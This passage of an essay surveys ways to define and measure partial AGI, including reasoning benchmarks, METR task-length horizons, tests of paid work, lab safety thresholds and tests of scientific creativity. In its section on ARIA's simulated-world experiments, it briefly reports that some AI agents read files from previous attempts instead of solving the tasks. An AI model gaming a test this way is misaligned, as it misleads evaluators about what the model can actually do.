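ARC-AGI leaves out language and knowledge of the world, which people use in almost everything they do. A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), includes both in 544 questions that people find simple but that AI had sometimes got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve following an instruction, tracking an object as it moves or noticing that a question rests on a false assumption.

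The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 321 questions. Each had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote variants that changed details such as names or the layout of a picture. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the team dropped any that fewer than three solved. After further checks for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 groups of four similar questions remained.

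On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, under which a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five averaged 86% under this standard, and small differences between models grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind under the stricter standard (63% against 92%).

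About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Models miscounted objects or misjudged positions, especially when one object partly covered another. More reasoning did little to help. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. Whether these failures count against everyday reasoning depends on which tasks are chosen, since a machine that helps in a kitchen has to count objects far more often than one that answers letters.

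In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, such as the key condition in a well-known riddle. These errors are closer to what most people mean by poor reasoning, though people make them too. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human test takers named a real treaty.

People answered 91% of the original questions in the final test correctly, which is less than the best models. The selection of questions favored people, because the researchers had removed questions that many people failed and kept ones that some earlier model had failed. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

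A model that scores 97% on this test may be more or less reliable than that in daily life. The researchers looked for weak spots when choosing questions, so a model would probably do better on an ordinary sample of simple questions. But each test question stands alone, and daily life often requires a long series of correct decisions.

Although 432 of the questions are private, a company could still train its models for this exam by generating millions of pictures of mugs and bunches of keys with known answers. Such training matters less here than it does for ARC-AGI, because a model that learned to count mugs in new pictures would have gained a useful everyday skill. But if it learned to count only mugs, its score would rise more than its ability to count other things, so the researchers want to keep adding new questions.

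### What 97% means over a hundred decisions

Even a small error rate matters over a long run of decisions, as with the office program's ten problems in a row. This table shows the chances for a machine that makes the right decision 97% of the time, if its errors are independent.

| Decisions in a row | Calculation | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.97⁵ | 86% |
| 20 | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |
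| 100 | 0.97¹⁰⁰ | 5% |

A machine would have to be right about 99.95% of the time to have a 95% chance of making a hundred decisions without a mistake.

Real errors, however, are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly 16 times in a row about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time, and it almost always answered the rest correctly.

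Consistent errors are easier to plan for than random ones, but harder to fix by trying again. If a machine always misreads one supplier's invoices, a manager can give those invoices to someone else, but asking the machine again will produce the same mistake. A second model may not help either. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

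In longer work, one error can also lead to others. An assistant who writes down the wrong date for a meeting may then book the wrong train and the wrong hotel. But people often notice their mistakes before any harm results. A cook who forgets the salt can taste the soup and add some. If the machine in the table corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.3% of its decisions would stay wrong, and its chance of finishing a hundred decisions without an uncorrected mistake would rise from 5% to 74%.

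People also need to be consistent. A person who answers each question correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the questions or try the variants, so we don't know how consistent people would be on this test, or whether the best models are less reliable than ordinary adults at these tasks.

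### Months of looking for a failure

A fixed set of questions can miss a weakness that nobody thought of. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes Legg's two-stage procedure for recognizing minimal AGI, which tries to deal with this problem. First, the machine has to pass a broad set of tests covering the mental tasks that people typically do. Then teams of people with full access to the system's details spend months looking for a typical task that it fails. If they find none, Legg would accept the machine as a minimal AGI.

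A company could practice for the first stage, as with any published set of tests. The second stage is harder to prepare for because the searchers can invent new tasks after the company has finished training. But if the company fixes the failures they find and submits the machine again, the machine may have learned to handle only those cases, so the search would have to start again with new tasks and preferably new people.

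It is hard to say when such a search should end. If tasks are chosen at random, a machine that completes 300 without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 tasks. The searchers in Legg's second stage instead look where they expect failures, so finding none is more impressive, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from it. It might also mean that the searchers were bad at searching. The organizers could check this by giving them a second machine with a few weaknesses that the organizers already know about.

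The rule also can't require that the searchers find no failures, because people would not pass either. Anyone who asked a few adults about a treaty that never existed could find a human failure in minutes. Legg was concerned with failures that would surprise us in a person. A fairer rule would have the same searchers look for weaknesses in ordinary adults under the same conditions, and end the search when they no longer found more surprising failures in the machine than in the adults. This would require paying many adults to answer strange questions for months.

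Humanity's First Exam was a small search of this kind. In a few weeks in mid-2026, its designers found hundreds of simple questions that leading models sometimes failed. The best models released since then answer nearly all of the final set, but even GPT-6.2 Astra fails a few every time, so it would not pass under a rule that allows no failures. Under the fairer rule, the result would depend on whether we would be surprised to see an adult make the same mistakes, such as miscounting a pile of keys.

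### A few days at work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested a test that is closer to an actual job. He calls it the Turing-AGI Test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and a video-call program. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do through the computer. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call center worker and then have it take calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

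A test in which a judge chooses a job for the machine covers abilities that ARC-AGI and Humanity's First Exam leave out. The machine has to remember what it learned days earlier, respond to criticism, and deal with customers who don't explain themselves well. It needs exceptional creativity only if the judge chooses a job that requires it.

Because the judge can invent the work, a company can't train a model on the exact test, but it can train one on call center work in general. Many companies would do so anyway because they want to sell such models. To test the ability to learn, a judge would have to choose something less predictable, such as the procedures of an imaginary company whose rules change on the third day.

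The result also depends on the judge, since one may set routine work and another may look for weaknesses, as in Legg's second stage. A few days of work in one job are also a small sample of what people do. Several judges, each choosing a different job, would make the test more reliable. They would also need to test several professionals in each job, because a machine might beat one who was having a bad week.

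## Defining the target by length of task and share of work

Ng's test gives the machine a few days of work instead of measuring its mental abilities. Researchers and companies have defined similar targets by the length of task a machine can finish or by the share of people's work it can do. Creativity is not part of either definition, so how much a machine needs depends on which tasks and jobs the tester counts.

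### From one second to one year

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested asking how long a system can keep up with people instead of whether it is an AGI. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

| Time allowed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognize an object, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
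| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Diagnose a patient, write a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Supervise a large project, make a new scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. His scale stops at a year because he believes people can almost always split longer projects into parts, and that nobody working on one part needs to understand the whole.

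He puts most tasks in white-collar jobs at one hour, but a 1-hour AGI would not define partial AGI well, because the length of a task is a poor guide to how much creativity it needs. A one-hour limit would exclude ordinary tasks such as organizing a wedding, which takes months but which people manage with patience and notes. It would also include some work that calls for talent, such as writing a good advertising slogan, which may take only a minute.

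### How METR measures length

The AI evaluation nonprofit METR has turned a similar idea into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who complete it successfully, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. The model then tries each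 task six times.

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near zero:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s × d))

Here p is the chance of success, and d is the number of times the horizon must double to equal the length of the task. For tasks shorter than the horizon, d is negative. When a task is as long as the horizon, d is zero and p is 50%. The slope s determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

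The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the machine works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where every fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

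In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. METR (2026) had already enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate from the old collection of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

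### What a higher success rate costs

An employer may not want a model that fails half the time. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, a model has a 35% chance of success at a task twice as long as its horizon and a 65% chance at one half as long. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and dividing it by the slope of 0.6 gives 1.83. The task must therefore be shorter than the horizon by 1.83 halvings, or a factor of about 3.6 (2 to the power of 1.83). The same calculation gives the other rows in this table.

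| Success rate | How many times shorter | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 75% | 3.6 | 7.6 hours |
| 80% | 5.0 | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 12.7 | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 202 | 8 minutes |

The slope is realistic for at least one model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, compared with 5.0 in the table. The last row is much less certain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

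When a machine reaches the target also depends on the success rate chosen. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the slope stays the same, a machine will reach any given task length at 75% success about six and a half months after reaching it at 50%.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

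### An hour of what?

The length of a horizon in hours depends heavily on the people and tasks used to measure it, even though hours look like a more natural unit than points on a test. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

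The same model can have a very different time horizon on another set of tasks. On WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, GPT-5 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, six times METR's figure. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. The doubling time on WeirdML was 4.8 months, so both sets of tasks show fast progress despite the different horizons.

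Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This supports a broader complaint by Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. We therefore can't infer from a machine's 6-hour horizon that three quarters of the work toward an 8-hour horizon is done.

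METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as a day of an employee's work. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks. Those models are now old, but the difference between tidy and messy work remains.

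### The same models at the office

AI companies have begun to measure how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets a partial target based on task length but gives no success rate.

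OpenAI published some success rates in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models. Tasks of equal length can evidently differ a great deal in difficulty.

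Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. At 80% success, Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google. Naam compares these with a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, whereas METR measured 27 hours at 50% success. With the slope of 0.6, METR's figure falls to 5.4 hours at 80% success, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

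Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15% of the staff's requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with the same slope, its horizon at 94% is about a fifth of its horizon at 80%. Even so, impossible requests would have to be common to explain a 27-fold gap. The data from OpenAI and Google are a strong reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of office work.

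### Is a discovery just a very long task?

Ngo lists new scientific discoveries among the tasks that take a month. If that is right, exceptional creativity is on the same scale as ordinary work but takes longer, and a machine will eventually achieve it if the length of the tasks it can complete keeps doubling.

METR measures a task's length by the times of people who succeeded at it. This works poorly for discoveries, because time is not a good measure of difficulty when nearly everyone fails however long they have. Einstein wrote his first paper on special relativity about five or six weeks after the decisive idea came to him in the spring of 1905. Counted from that idea, special relativity is a shorter task than writing a large computer program. Counted from when he first puzzled over light as a teenager, it is a ten-year task. Neither number explains why other physicists who had the same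 decade did not write the paper.

Like other definitions that compare machines with skilled people, Ngo's doesn't require exceptional creativity, because a t-AGI only has to beat most experts on most tasks. The comparison includes geniuses only when Ngo extends the scale to machines that beat any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a machine that beats all eight billion people, including every living genius, working together for a year.

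Very long tasks need not involve discovery. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting its proof so that a computer could check every step. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, rightly separates this from finding new mathematics. The job was enormous and demanded great skill, but Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s after years of work, so the agents knew that a proof existed and had its central ideas to work from.

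METR's newest tasks suggest that judgment is also partly separate from task length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show. These tasks test professional judgment rather than genius. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

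### Most economically valuable work

The other way to set a target is by share of work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that needs a person to check every step, and "outperform" means that matching people is not enough. "Most" presumably means over half, but that could be half of all occupations, working hours or wages.

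This definition does not require exceptional creativity, because so little paid work depends on it. The definition also leaves out much of everyday reasoning, because much of it is unpaid. For example, getting a reluctant child to school takes patience and ingenuity, but it doesn't count when parents do it because they aren't paid.

What counts as "economically valuable" work also changes over time. Offices once employed rooms full of people to do sums, so a machine that did all their arithmetic would have taken over a good share of valuable work. Today a cheap calculator can do the same arithmetic, and few people are paid to do it. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and people move to other work. Anyone who uses the definition should therefore name a year and count the work that people did then. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the start of AGI in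 this sense, but others dispute this.

Some forecasters define AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. The 90% could refer to kinds of job or to workers. If a machine can do nine out of ten kinds of office job but the tenth employs 30% of the workers, it meets the target for kinds of job but can replace only 70% of the workers. It is also unclear which jobs count as knowledge work. A plumber needs a great deal of knowledge but also does physical work. A psychiatrist mostly talks, but some patients will want to talk to a person.

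Employment figures can't quickly show whether a machine has met such a target, because contracts, regulations and cost may keep people in jobs for years after a machine could do them.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI introduced a test of paid work called GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare an AI model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

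When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out, although the test was built to measure the kind of work in OpenAI's definition.

A GDPval score of 83% means that graders liked the machine's result at least as much as the expert's 83% of the time, not that the machine can do 83% of the work. Two equally good professionals would each score a little over 50%, because both get credit for ties (55% if they tied 10% of the time). The machine also gets clear instructions and all the files it needs, whereas a worker often has to find out what the client wants.

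The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter standard. Scale AI, which supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The AI system gets the client's brief and files. Judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

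At launch, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Hinchcliffe reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, so a high score would not prove that a machine could hold a job. Many of the projects require professional creativity. An animator, for example, has to invent something the client will like. A partial AGI without such creativity could fail many of these projects and still reason well about ordinary life.

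In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to spreading a test across the whole economy. They expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields, so their test covers 11, including chip design, finance and biology, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. The test may help investors compare leading models, but it is a poor guide to partial AGI because most people couldn't do the work either.

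### Three quarters of the tasks, hardly any of the jobs

Even a perfect count of the tasks a machine can do would not show how many whole jobs it can do. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, each made up of ten different tasks, and a machine can do 750 of the 1,000 tasks. The number of jobs it can do from start to finish depends on how the other 250 tasks are distributed among the jobs.

| Where the 250 missing tasks are | Jobs the machine can do alone |
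|---|---|
| All in the same 25 jobs | 75 |
| Scattered at random | About 6 |
| Two or three in every job | 0 |

The 5.6% in the middle row is 0.75 to the tenth power. Real jobs probably lie between the extremes. A translator's tasks are much alike, so a machine may be able to do all of them or almost none. A head teacher's tasks range from managing budgets to comforting a child, so a machine may be able to do some of them but not others.

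Workers can lose their jobs even when a machine can't do any job alone. If every task takes the same time, each worker in the last row has only a quarter of the old work left, and 25 people could do what 100 did. If customers want more, the firm might instead keep everyone and produce four times as much. A target based on jobs therefore has to specify whether the machine must do the whole job or only enough of it that an employer needs fewer people.

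### When AI speeds up AI research

AI companies' safety frameworks contain another kind of target. They describe the abilities that would require stronger precautions if a model had them. One is the ability to do AI research, which could make AI improve so quickly that safeguards fall behind.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for how much a model can contribute to AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that models improve as much as they did from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

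Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 likewise has one threshold for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic once compared models with a worker, asking whether one could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Naam now describes a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. The difference matters for partial AGI because a machine that fully replaced a new researcher would need a good deal of everyday reasoning. It would have to make sense of a vague request, remember last week's meeting and notice when a colleague has misunderstood. A machine can double the pace of research without doing any of this if people do it instead.

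Anthropic may be close to that point. A METR study, summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed. If it accounted for between half and all of it, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.5 to 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

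A system could cross a threshold based on the pace of research and still fail a test of everyday reasoning. It might run a thousand experiments a night and find several ways to train models faster, while researchers write its instructions, keep its notes and correct it when it misunderstands them. The same system might be unable to plan a family's week or work out why two colleagues are quarreling. A machine with a typical adult's common sense and knowledge of programming would pass the everyday reasoning test but fall short of the research threshold.

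## How exceptional creativity is tested, and what AI has achieved

A partial AGI does not need the creativity behind great discoveries and works of art, but testers must be able to recognize that creativity to say that a machine lacks it. They can compare a machine's everyday reasoning with that of hundreds of adults, but hardly anyone could supply a human score for inventing a new physical theory. Researchers have therefore proposed indirect tests, such as whether a machine's designers can explain what it made, or whether it can repeat a famous discovery. Since September 2026, AI has also provided direct evidence by solving some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

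### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned this remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They thought Turing's conversation test encouraged trickery, since people who build chatbots to pass it know they have merely fooled the judges.

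A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something that its designer can't explain, even after studying how the machine works. The machine must be able to repeat the process, so a lucky hardware fault doesn't count. A story generator that fills in templates fails the test, however charming its stories are, because its programmer can point to the template and word list behind each one.

This test made more sense for the programs of 2001 than it does for language models. Engineers know how they train a language model, but they can't trace how its billions of parameters produce most of its sentences, so even a dull limerick might pass. If researchers later learned to trace this, the same model would start to fail without writing any worse, so the test measures how well we understand a machine rather than how creative it is.

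In 2014, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed Lovelace 2.0, a version that considers only the product. According to R&D World, a human evaluator asks for a type of creative work that meets certain conditions, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper in which nobody speaks. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets the conditions. A referee checks that the request isn't impossible. The story doesn't have to be good, and most adults could write one. Lovelace 2.0 therefore tests the everyday creativity that a partial AGI should have, and can't show whether a machine has the exceptional creativity of a great novelist.

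### Could a machine from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis suggested a much harder test in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The test fits his high bar for AGI, but passing it would prove less than he says, because a system could conceivably derive general relativity and still be unable to run an office.

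The choice of year affects the difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and realized that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The system would therefore start with several of Einstein's own ideas and have to find the rest, above all that gravity is a curvature of space and time. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which testers give an AI the knowledge that preceded a major breakthrough. For special relativity, the cut-off would be 1905.

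Nobody can run such a test on today's leading models, because they have read countless accounts of relativity. Someone has to train a new model on old text, which is scarce. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Meta used about 15 trillion for its 2024 Llama 3.1 models, nearly 280 times as many. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie, the model described in *Introducing talkie*, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They hope to find more than a trillion, which they think would be enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Both collections are mostly in English, although much of the physics that Einstein relied on was in German.

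The old text is also full of errors, because computers transcribed it from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer tools that use AI make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

Later knowledge also gets into the training data in other ways. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that the United Nations exists. Such knowledge can come from library stamps and catalog entries, introductions added to old works, and misdated documents. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can add more, since developers normally use modern examples. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers built from the words of pre-1913 documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the". For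 the 1911 test, one footnote about curved space in a later edition of a physics book could give away the answer.

The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
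| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Luo's team built TypewriterLM. Some of the questions are unfair to old models because they concern later knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed these from their own tests, the gap between Talkie and a modern model of the same design shrank by about half. Even so, a model that barely beats guessing on school science has no realistic chance of discovering general relativity, and we can learn little from its failure about what a better model could do.

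*AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese article on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes the work of the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping that it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the imaginary elevator that helped Einstein connect gravity with acceleration. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Mostly the model failed, producing phrases that sounded like old physics but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

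### The trouble with one famous answer

Hla's experiment shows how an examiner's knowledge can affect the result. The elevator was a large hint. We notice the remark about pulses because we know about light quanta, whereas a physicist in 1900 might have ignored it. If testers ran a model a million times and picked the answer closest to Einstein's, they would be doing the hardest part of the job for it. A fairer test would let the system submit only one theory, and would require it to write down the equations and use them to calculate Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds without help.

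A single discovery is also a small test. A model might succeed through luck or because later material leaked into its training data, and its failure would prove little, since nearly all the physicists of 1911 failed too. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can arrive at several later inventions, including a helicopter patented in 1935 and the photocopying process patented in 1942. With dozens of such cases, testers could calculate a success rate.

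ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has AI agents do experiments in simulated worlds to discover hidden rules that exist nowhere else, so they can't rely on famous answers. When early versions of the test left old files visible, some agents looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates real discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, so that a modern model can't simply recall the name of the solution, though it might still recognize the idea. Made-up worlds avoid that problem, but someone has to write the hidden rules, so the answer is always an idea that a person has already had.

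Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail the 1911 test however much old text they had. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If metals expand when heated, a metal rail will expand in the sun. Induction infers the rule from many observations of heated metal. Abduction proposes a new explanation, for instance that heat is the motion of tiny particles. Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because there was hardly any data, or by deduction, because the theory's axioms were what he had to find. In his view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

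The history of the ether makes this somewhat plausible. Physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects become shorter as they move through the ether. A model trained to predict the physics papers of 1900 would learn to make similar repairs to existing theories.

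But a model can suggest unpopular ideas when asked, and Zahavy doesn't show that the right one could never be among them. Recognizing which idea is worth years of work may be harder. In an experiment Zhang describes, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but produced a different, wrong law for each system. It was a specialized model of orbits, so the result doesn't settle what the best language models can do.

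### What AI has proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of machine time if all of them ran throughout. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the agents used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra's part was to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

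How much people contributed is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If OpenAI is right, its agents reached a similar method independently, which would be much stronger evidence of creativity than carrying out an important idea that people supplied, as Buckmaster's account implies they did.

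On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own result, a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this stronger result would have been huge news if Alpöge had not announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

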